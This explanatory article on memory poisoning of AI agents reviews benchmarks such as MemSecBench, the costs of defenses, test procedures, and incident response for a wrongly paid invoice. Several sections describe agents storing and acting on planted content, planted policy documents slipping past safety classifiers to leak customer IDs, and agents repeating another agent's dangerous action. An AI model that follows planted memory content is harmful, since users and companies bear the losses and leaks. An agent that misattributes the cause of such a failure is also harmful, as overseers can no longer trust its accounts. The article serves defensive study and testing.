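MemSecBench has 310 cases covering 48 settings in software, science, daily life and office work. In the paper's opening illustration, which is very similar to the July invoice example, the agent fails to store the end date from an onboarding PDF.

Each case starts with a clean memory that contains only harmless entries, and it has three stages:

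1. **Write:** the agent does an ordinary task that exposes it to the planted content.
2. **Execute:** in a new session, a user requests another ordinary task without mentioning that content.
3. **Forget:** starting from a separate copy of the same poisoned memory, the agent receives a neutral request to review what it has stored and correct anything unsafe.

Chen and colleagues ran every case once on each of the 24 combinations of two agent programs (OpenClaw and HERMES), four memory systems and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5). The table shows the average results at the seven checkpoints. In the first five rows, a case counts only if it also passed the earlier checkpoints.

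| Stage | Checkpoint | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The memory system accepts a write | 91.1% of all cases |
| Write | The planted content is in memory afterward | 84.2% of all cases |
| Execute | The agent recalls it | 76.1% of all cases |
| Execute | The agent follows it | 53.7% of all cases |
| Execute | The consequence appears in a service record | 50.3% of all cases |
| Forget | The planted content is gone or neutralized | 86.3% of poisoned cases |
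| Forget | Every required harmless memory remains | 62.5% of poisoned cases |

The consequence followed in 59.6% of the cases where the planted content persisted. The agent repaired its memory selectively, meeting both Forget conditions, in 56.1% of them. Most failed repairs removed something harmless along with the falsehood.

The consequence must appear in the records of a simulated web service, mail server or code repository, and 22 cases also require a matching exported file. An agent's claim, plan or draft does not count. If a service log is unavailable, the benchmark records an error rather than a safe result.

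Ordinary code scores the first checkpoint, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judges the other six from the stored evidence. On a sample of 500 judgments, it agreed with one human annotator 90.6% of the time and with another 91.8%. That agreement is high enough to trust the broad pattern of results. But Chen and colleagues report no other measure of the judge's reliability, so readers can't tell whether it makes one kind of error more often than the other.

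The largest drop comes between recalling the content and following it. About 94% of the cases in which the agent followed the content ended with the consequence, a figure calculated by dividing the averages. In the case the paper describes in most detail, the simulated gateway accepted the agent's message. A commit check would act at this point.

The rates are high partly because of how the cases begin. In one example, the Write task includes an instruction to save the planted exception to long-term memory. In 135 of the 310 cases, the content comes from conversation with the user. The 84.2% is therefore weak evidence about how often an agent would store a false statement from a stranger's PDF.

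### Why the memory systems differed

Averaging the published results over the three models gives this comparison, in which "repaired" again counts only poisoned cases:

| Memory system | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: end to end | OpenClaw: repaired | HERMES: stored | HERMES: end to end | HERMES: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 83% | 52% | 68% | 78% | 53% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 44% | 62% | 93% | 57% | 51% |
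| Mem0 with entity links | 75% | 43% | 60% | 94% | 55% | 41% |
| A-MEM | 86% | 50% | 90% | 89% | 48% | 31% |

No memory system is safest in every case. Switching from built-in memory to Mem0 made attacks less successful on OpenClaw but more successful on HERMES. One likely reason is that OpenClaw's built-in memory keeps notes in ordinary files, while HERMES's uses two small stores limited to 3,575 characters in total. Mem0 has no such limit, which may be why HERMES kept more planted content with it.

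A memory system's settings affect test results as much as the choice of product does. Mem0 normally stored the submitted text unchanged in these tests, but in *MemoryDojo* it stored only extracted facts and kept the planted text less often than the other systems did.

It is harder to explain why A-MEM's repair rate was 90% on OpenClaw but 31% on HERMES. A-MEM deletes an entry only when the agent confirms its exact identifier after a search. This rule should protect harmless entries, but it applied on both programs, so it can't by itself explain the gap. Chen and colleagues compared complete setups, including the code that connects each memory system to each agent, so their results don't show which part caused the difference.

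The model also affected the results. GPT-5.5, probably the strongest of the three, completed the attack in about 65% of poisoned cases, compared with 53% for MiniMax-M3. This gives no reason to expect a stronger model to ignore a planted memory. With 310 cases, chance alone could move a rate near 50% by about 5.6 points either way, so small differences between single configurations deserve little weight.

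### What defenses cost when nobody attacks

Most of an agent's work involves no attack, so a builder also needs to know how a defense affects ordinary tasks. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defenses on harmless conversations. An agent with Mem0 read 750 conversation turns and then answered 255 questions about them, three times for each defense. The model, memory system and grading stayed the same.

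Three of the defenses screened each turn before the agent stored anything. Sanitization checked for eight patterns typical of injected instructions, the provenance check blocked turns that did not come from the user, and anomaly detection used a model to flag suspicious-looking turns. The fourth defense, a reranker, used a model to assess whether each memory should be trusted once the agent had recalled it.

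| Defense | Change in correct answers (percentage points) | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | +0.7 | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns |
| Provenance check | +0.8 | 0% | 0 of 2,250 turns |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | 1.5% | 9 of 2,250 turns |
| Reranker | +0.6 | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 recalled memories |
| All four together | +4.7 | 4.5% | 9 turns and 1.3% of recalled memories |

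None of the defenses measurably reduced accuracy, but the study could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. The gains of 4.7 points are probably not real benefits, because blocking one turn changes what the agent stores afterward, and ordinary variation between memory stores is large. Accuracy on one conversation rose by nine points with the provenance check, even though the check blocked nothing.

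Much of what the reranker did also didn't show up in the accuracy scores. It withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. In a manual review of 50 withheld memories, only two were rightly withheld, while 26 were relevant to the question. Withholding those 26 turned a right answer into a wrong one in only three cases. But a payment agent might wrongly pay an invoice if the withheld memory were a note that the company is disputing it.

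The provenance check did not reduce useful work in the test conversations, but that result doesn't show how it would affect an invoice agent. Those conversations had no record of where each turn came from, so the program treated every turn as the user's. An invoice agent works mostly with outside documents, where a strict rule about origin can block nearly everything useful, as heavy trust weighting did in Karunanidhi's test.

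These tasks also involved answering questions rather than changing records, and defenses can reduce performance far more on tasks that need tools. Bhowmik cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

Token use varies just as widely. *CapLite* (2026) compared defenses for agents that run on small models. An undefended agent used 28,000 tokens per task, one with CaMeL used 93,700, and one with CapLite, the paper's own defense, used 17,100. Another defense, DRIFT, added almost no tokens and completed more tasks under attack than CapLite, but it let 214 attacks through, compared with none for CapLite.

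A builder should measure a defense's overhead on runs without an attack. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defense that should have roughly doubled an agent's token use. With Gemini 2.5 Flash under attack, token use was hardly higher than without the defense, because the undefended agent also used tokens on the attacker's task.

The defended and undefended agents must also run on the same model. An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the defended agent had answered with a different model. The change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the rest could have been chance.

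### A test procedure

The following procedure uses test versions of the payment service, the mail server and every other outside system, so that no real money moves.

1. Write down the correct final state for each task: which records may change, to what values, and which workflow triggers may fire. Everything else must stay as it was. Someone should complete the task by hand to confirm that it is possible.

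2. Start every run from the same saved database, memory and clock setting. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage in some tests by reading files left over from earlier runs. The clock matters because Mem0 puts the current date into the prompt it uses to extract memories. When Bhowmik built memory from one conversation on two different days, the results matched on at most 47 of 150 turns.

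3. Give each poisoned task a harmless twin that differs only in the planted fact. In the poisoned version of the invoice task, the PDF lists 8842, and in the twin it lists 3310. A third version, in which the supplier really has changed banks and the company has confirmed it, tests whether the agent pays the new account. An agent that refuses every payment passes only the first. Pan and colleagues have a program check, before any run starts, that each pair differs only as intended.

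4. Confirm that all the parts are connected. The researchers behind *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) discovered that one of their harmless tests had given the agent memory tools but no memories to find. Correcting this happened not to change the result. Bhowmik's earlier code had a more dangerous fault: if a call to the defense kept failing, the code treated the content as safe. The log should show whether the agent read the planted text and whether the defense ran, and a run in which either failed should count as an error.

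5. Continue into later sessions. After the agent has read the planted text, give it a series of ordinary tasks in fresh sessions, some of them weeks later by the test clock. Do this once with an empty memory and once with a long history already loaded.

6. Compare the records before and after. A program should list every record that the run created, changed or deleted, every trigger that fired, and every message or payment that reached an outside service. Move the clock forward before comparing, because an invoice marked "approved" may not lead to a payment until an overnight trigger runs.

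7. Let people who know the defense attack it. They should see its rules and its approval screen, and develop their attacks on separate practice tasks. In *MemoryDojo*, text tuned to the memory system affected more runs on all five systems.

8. Read a sample of the transcripts, from passes as well as failures. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on one research benchmark, Anthropic reports, and 95% after researchers corrected the grading and relaxed the limits of the program it ran in.

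Running the whole set with and without the defense shows how many wrong writes the defense prevents, how many correct ones it blocks and how many approvals it requests.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose the defended agent makes no wrong writes in 300 independent runs with poisoned content. If its true rate of wrong writes is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^{300}$. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

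$$(1-r)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If an agent makes no wrong writes in 300 test runs, its true error rate could still be about 1%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would make about five wrong payments if it met 500 false account numbers. The limit is about $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs without a wrong write, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. A single wrong write in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

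The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If a tester repeats 30 cases ten times each and the agent behaves the same way on every repeat, the test has only 30 independent results, and the limit is about 10%. Cases written from one template have a similar problem. Gao and colleagues tracked which family each case belonged to so that a few templates would not dominate their benchmark. A shared fault, such as the test server running out of memory, can also make several runs fail together.

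The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, so it may not hold for attacks the testers did not think of.

### Weighing a defense against the work it blocks

A defense is worth having if the losses it prevents exceed the work it costs. For one month,

$$\text{net benefit} = N\,p\,(r_0 - r_1)\,L - (B\,c_B + A\,c_A + T)$$

Here $N$ is the number of payments and $p$ is the share in which the agent reads a false account number, whether it was planted or is an honest mistake. In those cases, the agent pays the wrong account at rate $r_0$ without the defense and $r_1$ with it, and each wrong payment costs $L$ on average. The defense wrongly holds $B$ correct payments at a cost of $c_B$ each and requests $A$ approvals at $c_A$ each. $T$ is the cost of the extra computing.

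All the figures in this example are invented. A company makes 10,000 payments a month, and in 20 of them the agent encounters a false account number ($p$ = 1 in 500). A wrong payment costs $15,000, a wrongly held payment $40 and an approval $4.

| | No defense | Commit check | Commit check, and a person approves every payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments per false account number met | 40% | 4% | 1% |
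| Expected loss | $120,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| Correct payments wrongly held | 0 | 50, costing $2,000 | 150, costing $6,000 |
| Approvals | 0 | 0 | 10,000, costing $40,000 |
| Total monthly cost | $120,000 | $14,000 | $49,000 |

The commit check saves $106,000 a month. Also requiring approval of every payment prevents another $9,000 in losses but costs $44,000 more. The table leaves out computing costs because they are small here. If the model costs 10 cents per payment, even a defense that triples token use adds only $2,000 a month.

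When a test finds no wrong payments, the calculation should use the upper limit, about 1% after 300 clean runs, instead of zero. Of the figures in the calculation, a company is least likely to know $p$, but it can calculate the value of $p$ at which a defense breaks even. In this example, the commit check pays for itself if the agent meets a false account number in more than about 1 payment in 27,000. Adding approval of every payment is worthwhile only above about 1 in 100. A company that doesn't know whether its true figure is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000 can still decide, because at both rates the commit check is worthwhile and approving every payment is not.

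Approvals make more sense for selected payments. Leaving aside wrongly held payments, an approval is worth its $4 if

$$p\,(r_1 - r_2)\,L > 4$$

where $r_1$ is the wrong-payment rate with the commit check alone, $r_2$ is the rate with approval added, and $L$ is now the amount of that payment. For an ordinary $48,200 invoice, the left side is $0.002 \times 0.03 \times 48{,}200 \approx 2.89$, so the approval costs more than it saves. If the supplier's account changed recently, the chance that it is false might be 1 in 20. The same approval is then worth about $72.

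In these averages, one loss of $1 million counts the same as 100 losses of $10,000, although the single loss could close a small company. Such a company should require approval at a lower amount than the formula gives. Attackers may also learn which payments go through without approval and request amounts just below the limit, so $p$ can rise after the company sets the limit.

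## Tracing and undoing wrong writes

Suppose the $48,200 does go to the account ending in 8842, because someone copied that number from the onboarding PDF into the vendor database in June. On August 10 the supplier's statement arrives and lists the invoice as unpaid. By then the account number also appears in the payment history, the agent's June note, a summary of July's work and a saved procedure for paying this supplier. The finance department's July report counts the invoice as paid. Correcting any one of these records would leave the others unchanged.

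### The order of work

The company has to act quickly, because the agent may pay the next invoice the same way and the bank's chance of recovering the money falls with time. But a hasty repair can destroy the evidence. A workable order is:

1. Stop further writes. Block payments to this supplier and to 8842, suspend the workflow triggers that read the supplier's record, and stop the agent from saving memories. Call the bank. Call the supplier on a number the company had before June, and ask whether 8842 was ever theirs.
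2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the memory store, the database's change history, the agent's logs and the PDF before anyone edits them, and note which model and settings the agent used on July 13.
3. Find the false premise and the place where it entered.
4. Find every record, memory and report that relied on it.
5. Correct them, starting with the vendor database, since the commit check compares every payment with it.
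6. Confirm the repair in a test copy before allowing payments again.

The payment program should enforce the block in the first step. Telling the agent to stop only adds a sentence to its context, and the agent may still follow the old note.

### When the model gets the blame

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies failures that many people would first blame on the model, but that have another cause. The researchers built a reporting system of three agents, which look up policies, summarize them and write a report for executives. All three search one shared document store, and the system saves their output there after each session. The researchers added one document that looked like company policy to the store's 90 genuine documents. It led the agents to include data that the real rules forbid in these reports, such as customer ID numbers.

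The store kept no record of who had uploaded what, so the agents treated the planted document as the company's own. Of the 70 planted documents the researchers tried, 65 changed the reports without triggering either of the two classifiers used as the main test. In 59 of those 65 cases, the agent cited the planted document as its authority in its reasoning. In a longer test of the 14 strongest documents, the share of compliant output fell to about a fifth of its starting level within five sessions and was no higher after 20 sessions.

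Two general-purpose classifiers flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports, although the paper's abstract states that four safety classifiers detected nothing at 510 checkpoints. AprielGuard, which its developers trained to detect memory poisoning, raised no alarm at 508 checkpoints. The amount of harm is uncertain, because a plain text search found the forbidden field in 19% of outputs and a judging model found it in 88%.

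The researchers then gave 64 of the failures to three existing methods for diagnosing agent errors. One method attributed all 64 to the model, which is the result the abstract highlights. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third gave an ambiguous result for all 64.

A company that trusted the first method would retrain the model. That changes the model's weights but leaves the planted document in the store, where the next session's search will find it. Replacing the model also leaves the document there. In tests on five models, planted documents raised the share of rule-breaking output by an average of between 51 and 69 percentage points. All five are small open models, so a current one might resist more often. Retraining can seem to work if testers start each test with an empty memory, because the model then never sees the document.

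Ahad and colleagues also prove that a badly trained agent with a clean memory could have produced the same logs as an agent with a poisoned one. Investigators therefore can't diagnose poisoning from the model's behavior alone. They could still have asked the compliance department whether it had issued the planted policy, since the agent usually cited that policy in its reasoning.

### Removing one memory at a time

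The same paper proposes a counterfactual test, which removes a suspected entry and checks whether the failure still happens:

1. Rerun the failed task several times with the memory unchanged. Continue only if the failure recurs in most runs.
2. Rank the stored entries by how often searches return them.
3. Remove the first entry and rerun the task several times.
4. If the failure stops, that entry is the cause. If not, put it back and try the next.

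The test doesn't require judging whether a text looks suspicious. It was tried on 25 attack scenarios, but in one the failure didn't recur on the first rerun, so the test couldn't identify a cause. It found the planted document in 21 of the other 24 and flagged nothing in 14 harmless scenarios. A forensic tool that inspects content found none of the planted documents. In the three cases the test missed, the model kept including patient identifiers after the researchers removed the document, because earlier output had filled the store with clinical vocabulary.

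A payment agent could easily run into a similar problem. By August, several entries contain 8842, so removing any one of them changes nothing and the test would find none of them responsible. Running the test on the memory as it stood on July 13 helps, because the later copies did not exist yet. But the June note and the vendor record were both sources by then, so the investigator would have to neutralize them at the same time.

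Trying every combination takes many runs. With 20 candidates and five runs each, single removals take at most $5 \times (20+1) = 105$ runs, and testing all 190 pairs takes another 950. An investigator who knows that the note and the vendor record both came from the PDF can remove them together, which takes only a few runs.

### What an execution trace must record

An *execution trace* is the record of what an agent read, called and wrote. To trace a changed field back to the text that led to it, an investigator needs an unbroken chain of identifiers. The database's change history must include the identifier of the tool call that made the change. The log of that call must list its arguments and every item in the context at the time, and each recalled memory must be linked to the documents it came from. The log should also keep the exact version of each item, because a document may change after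 the agent reads it.

Some of these links can be logged directly, while others have to be inferred. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on the subject and classifies links by how they can be established. A program can log that a search returned a note, but inferring whether the note changed the agent's decision takes a rerun without the note or a system that tracks the flow of information. The agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence, because models sometimes name sources that had no effect on their decision and leave out memories that did.

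| Link in the July case | How the company can know it |
|---|---|
| The payment call contained 8842 | Logged |
| The search on July 13 returned the June note | Logged, if the system saves the identifiers of recalled entries |
| The June note came from the PDF | Logged, if the note has a parent field; otherwise a guess from the matching digits |
| An employee copied 8842 from the PDF into the vendor record | A guess, unless the employee noted the source |
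| The note or the vendor record caused the payment | An inference from reruns |
| The agent "verified" the account | The agent's own statement, until someone finds the lookup in the log |

More detailed logging would not confirm the guesses, because even a log of every word the model produced would not show which document led to 8842. The survey therefore advises keeping logs at the level of individual steps and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay a run. It adds that a company may also need the source of each argument passed to a high-impact tool.

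The survey also separates influence from support, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. The investigator has to check whether anything in the context besides the false memory was a good reason to pay 8842. If the vendor record was the only such reason, the company needs to repair both the agent's memory and its own process for maintaining that record.

None of the systems in the survey's comparison was reported to protect its traces from later editing. An unprotected trace is good enough for fixing bugs but not for settling a dispute about $48,200. Traces also contain account numbers and private messages, so companies have a reason to delete them early. The July error went unnoticed for four weeks and Meta's account breach for more than six, so a log deleted after 14 days would have been gone before either was discovered.

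### Finding everything that relied on the premise

Once the investigator knows the premise behind a wrong write, the next step is to find everything else the agent based on it. Few systems support this. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any form of rollback. It also warns that deleting an entry from the main store often leaves its content in summaries and in the numerical search index.

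Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested a repair that follows recorded links. It starts from memories that someone has already identified as false and collects

$$\mathcal{A}_0 = \bigcup_{m \in \mathcal{F}} \mathrm{Reach}(r(m))$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of false memories and $r(m)$ is the point where the error in memory $m$ began, usually the step that wrote it. $\mathrm{Reach}$ gives everything connected to that point by a chain of recorded links leading forward from it, which excludes steps that merely happened later. The program then keeps any item with independent support, deletes the false memories, quarantines unsupported copies and reruns the steps that the final answer needs.

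The researchers compared this with simpler repairs on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They also repeated each repaired task to see whether the error came back. Multiplying the share of right answers by the share of those that were still right on repeat gives the share of cases that were fixed and stayed fixed:

| Repair | Right answer after repair | Of those, wrong again on repeat | Fixed and stayed fixed | Good memories kept |
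|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% |
| Delete everything the agent recalled | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% |
| Let a model decide what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% |
| Follow links, rerun the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% |
| Follow links, rerun nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% |

The targeted repair gives the most right answers immediately, but it ranks third once returning errors are counted. Rerunning nearly everything took about 24 model calls per case instead of 6, which is a trivial expense after a wrong payment. Outdated memories were the hardest to fix. With the targeted repair, the error returned in 78.1% of the recovered cases involving them, which is discouraging if the outdated memory is an expired bank account. All the main results come from single runs on GPT-4o, an old model. Every method also started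 with the false memories already identified, so the study does not show how well they could be found.

The support check can also miss a wrong payment, because it passes any step that has one sound source, even if that source backs only part of the step. The agent's plan to pay $48,200 to 8842 took the amount from the genuine invoice, so the check could keep the whole plan, including the wrong account. In the tests, 141 of 143 memories derived from affected material passed a similar check and the program quarantined none, so the tests provide little evidence of how well it removes copies. A stricter rule would require separate support for each consequential value.

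*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) is more cautious. It first withdraws every summary, cached output and procedure derived from the bad entry, then rebuilds them and restores only those that pass validation. This seems the better default for an agent that moves money, because a missing note usually means only another lookup. Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is riskier. In Chen and colleagues' MemSecBench, agents removed the falsehood and kept every required good memory in only 56.1% of poisoned cases.

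Memory links also don't extend to records outside the memory system, so the investigator should search the vendor database, other suppliers' records, pending payments and saved reports for 8842 and the July payment's identifier. If 8842 appears under a second supplier, the company is probably dealing with fraud.

### Withdrawn records that keep coming back

Withdrawing the June note works only if the agent stops receiving it, but some memory systems keep returning withdrawn records. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* found that agents acted on such records 15.0% to 60.0% of the time, depending on the model, and that this rate did not correlate with the models' general ability.

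Some designs did keep withdrawn policies from agents. When the researchers replaced a policy directly in the store, LangMem and Cognee deleted the old one, and Mem0 kept it but withheld it by default. Agents took no unsafe action in 2,430 trials in which they saw only the current policy. Mem0's protection depends on one setting, and turning it off made agents act unsafely in 39 of the 81 combinations of scenario and model, all of which had been safe before.

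Those successes required software that explicitly replaced the record. A correction in ordinary text often failed to mark the old policy as withdrawn, so an employee who tells the agent in chat that 8842 is wrong may not withdraw anything. Checking the agent's chosen action against current policy was also a poor substitute. A filter that did this still let through unsafe actions in 18.1% of trials, even though the researchers had given it the text of the withdrawn policies.

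A further experiment gave agents working tools in a decoy environment. With a withdrawn policy in the store, they used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. Filtering out withdrawn records cut this to 8, while a guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands left it at 62. The first agent also saved a record of its decision. A second agent that read this record repeated the dangerous action in 42 of the 62 cases. With the filter on, it still did so in 13, because nobody had withdrawn the record of the decision.

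The company therefore has to remove the July summary and the saved procedure from the memory store along with the June note. It can keep copies in an archive that no agent searches. Someone should then run the search the agent would run before paying this supplier and read every result. Every agent that shares the store needs the same check, because a filter on one agent's searches doesn't affect the others' searches.

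### Compensating transactions and sagas

A company can't delete a payment the way it can delete a memory. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, treats a transfer or message as committed once it leaves for the outside service, because it can't be rolled back automatically after that point. The remaining option is a *compensating transaction*, a new transaction that reverses the effect of the old one, as a refund does for a charge.

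A *saga* plans for this in advance. It divides a long job into small transactions and gives each one a compensating transaction. If an agent books a flight ($T_1$) and a hotel ($T_2$) but cannot get a car, the program cancels the hotel ($C_2$) and then the flight ($C_1$):

$$T_1,\ T_2,\ T_3\ \text{fails},\ C_2,\ C_1$$

Undoing steps in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) uses the same order for agents' tool calls and requires the agent to wait for each call to finish before starting the next.

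Restoring a backup from July 12 would erase the good changes made since then. In a company that makes 10,000 payments a month, the lost changes would include the records of roughly 9,000 payments. The restored database would list those paid invoices as unpaid, and the agent might pay them again. Restoring the backup would not recover the $48,200 either. The backup is more useful on a separate machine, where an investigator can look up old values.

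*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) builds sagas into an existing agent framework. The program logs each tool call and pairs each tool with one that undoes it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". It takes the inputs for the cancellation, such as the confirmation number, from the original call. Ordinary code runs the rollback, whereas in SagaLLM, an earlier system, a model works out the compensating steps. Perera and colleagues consider this risky because the model may invent steps. They report that RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in time and token use on complex tasks.

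RAC has two gaps. It starts a rollback only when a tool fails or when a test written by the builder finds a problem. The payment to 8842 produced no error, so a person, or a program that compares the books with supplier statements, would have to start the reversal. RAC also treats any tool without a compensating partner as having no side effects, which is dangerous if the tool sends e-mail. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has the builder classify each action as fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible before the agent runs, and requires explicit permission for irreversible actions.

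A request to return the money, like a payment, may go through even if the bank's system reports an error. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) says the same of outside services in general, and adds that the company's own log can't make up for a receiver that doesn't recognize duplicates. *Agent libOS* (2026) likewise finds that guarantees about outside effects depend on specific mechanisms, such as completion records. The company should check the status of its request before sending another.

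Restoring a whole record can also erase other people's work. If the supplier's address changed legitimately in July, restoring the June version would undo that change. The correction should change only the account field, and only if it still contains 8842.

### What the company cannot take back

*POLAR* (2026) reviews research that has established that actions can be more or less reversible. If the $48,200 is still in the account, the receiving bank may return it. If the account holder has withdrawn it, the company is left with a legal or insurance claim. The company still owes the supplier, so it may end up paying $96,400 for one invoice.

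The idempotency key that prevents duplicate payments may now block the correct payment to 3310, because it is the second for the same invoice. The payment program needs an authorized way to issue a replacement payment, with its own key and a link to the failed payment. The agent should not be able to issue replacements itself, because a false claim that a payment had failed would then be enough to make it pay twice.

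The company cannot unsend messages either. If the agent e-mailed the supplier that it had paid to 8842, the company can only send a correction. People who used the July report to make decisions also need a correction, and the report's distribution list may be the only record of who they are.

| Affected item | Correction | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to 8842 | Ask the bank for the money; book its return or loss as a new entry; pay 3310 as a linked replacement | Bank statement and the supplier's next statement |
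| Supplier record | Change the account back to 3310 after the call to the supplier | A second person reads the change history |
| Payment history | Keep the entry and mark it as an error | The approval screen no longer counts 8842 as an account paid before |
| June note | Move it to the archive | The agent's usual search does not return it |
| July summary and saved procedure | Withdraw them and rebuild from sound sources | A search of the text and the index finds no 8842 |
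| July report | Reissue it with the invoice unpaid on July 31 and the $48,200 listed as money to recover | Everyone who received the old version has the new one |

If the supplier recognizes 8842 as its own temporary account, the repair is easier. The money may have reached the supplier, or the bank may have returned it when the account closed. The company should find out which happened before it sends a replacement payment. The memories still need correcting, because the account expired on June 30.

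For the final check, the company gives the test copy a new invoice from this supplier and runs the task several times in fresh sessions. Each run should look up the supplier and propose 3310. Someone should then review the queue of held triggers before switching them back on, because they may all run at once and one may still contain a payment to 8842.
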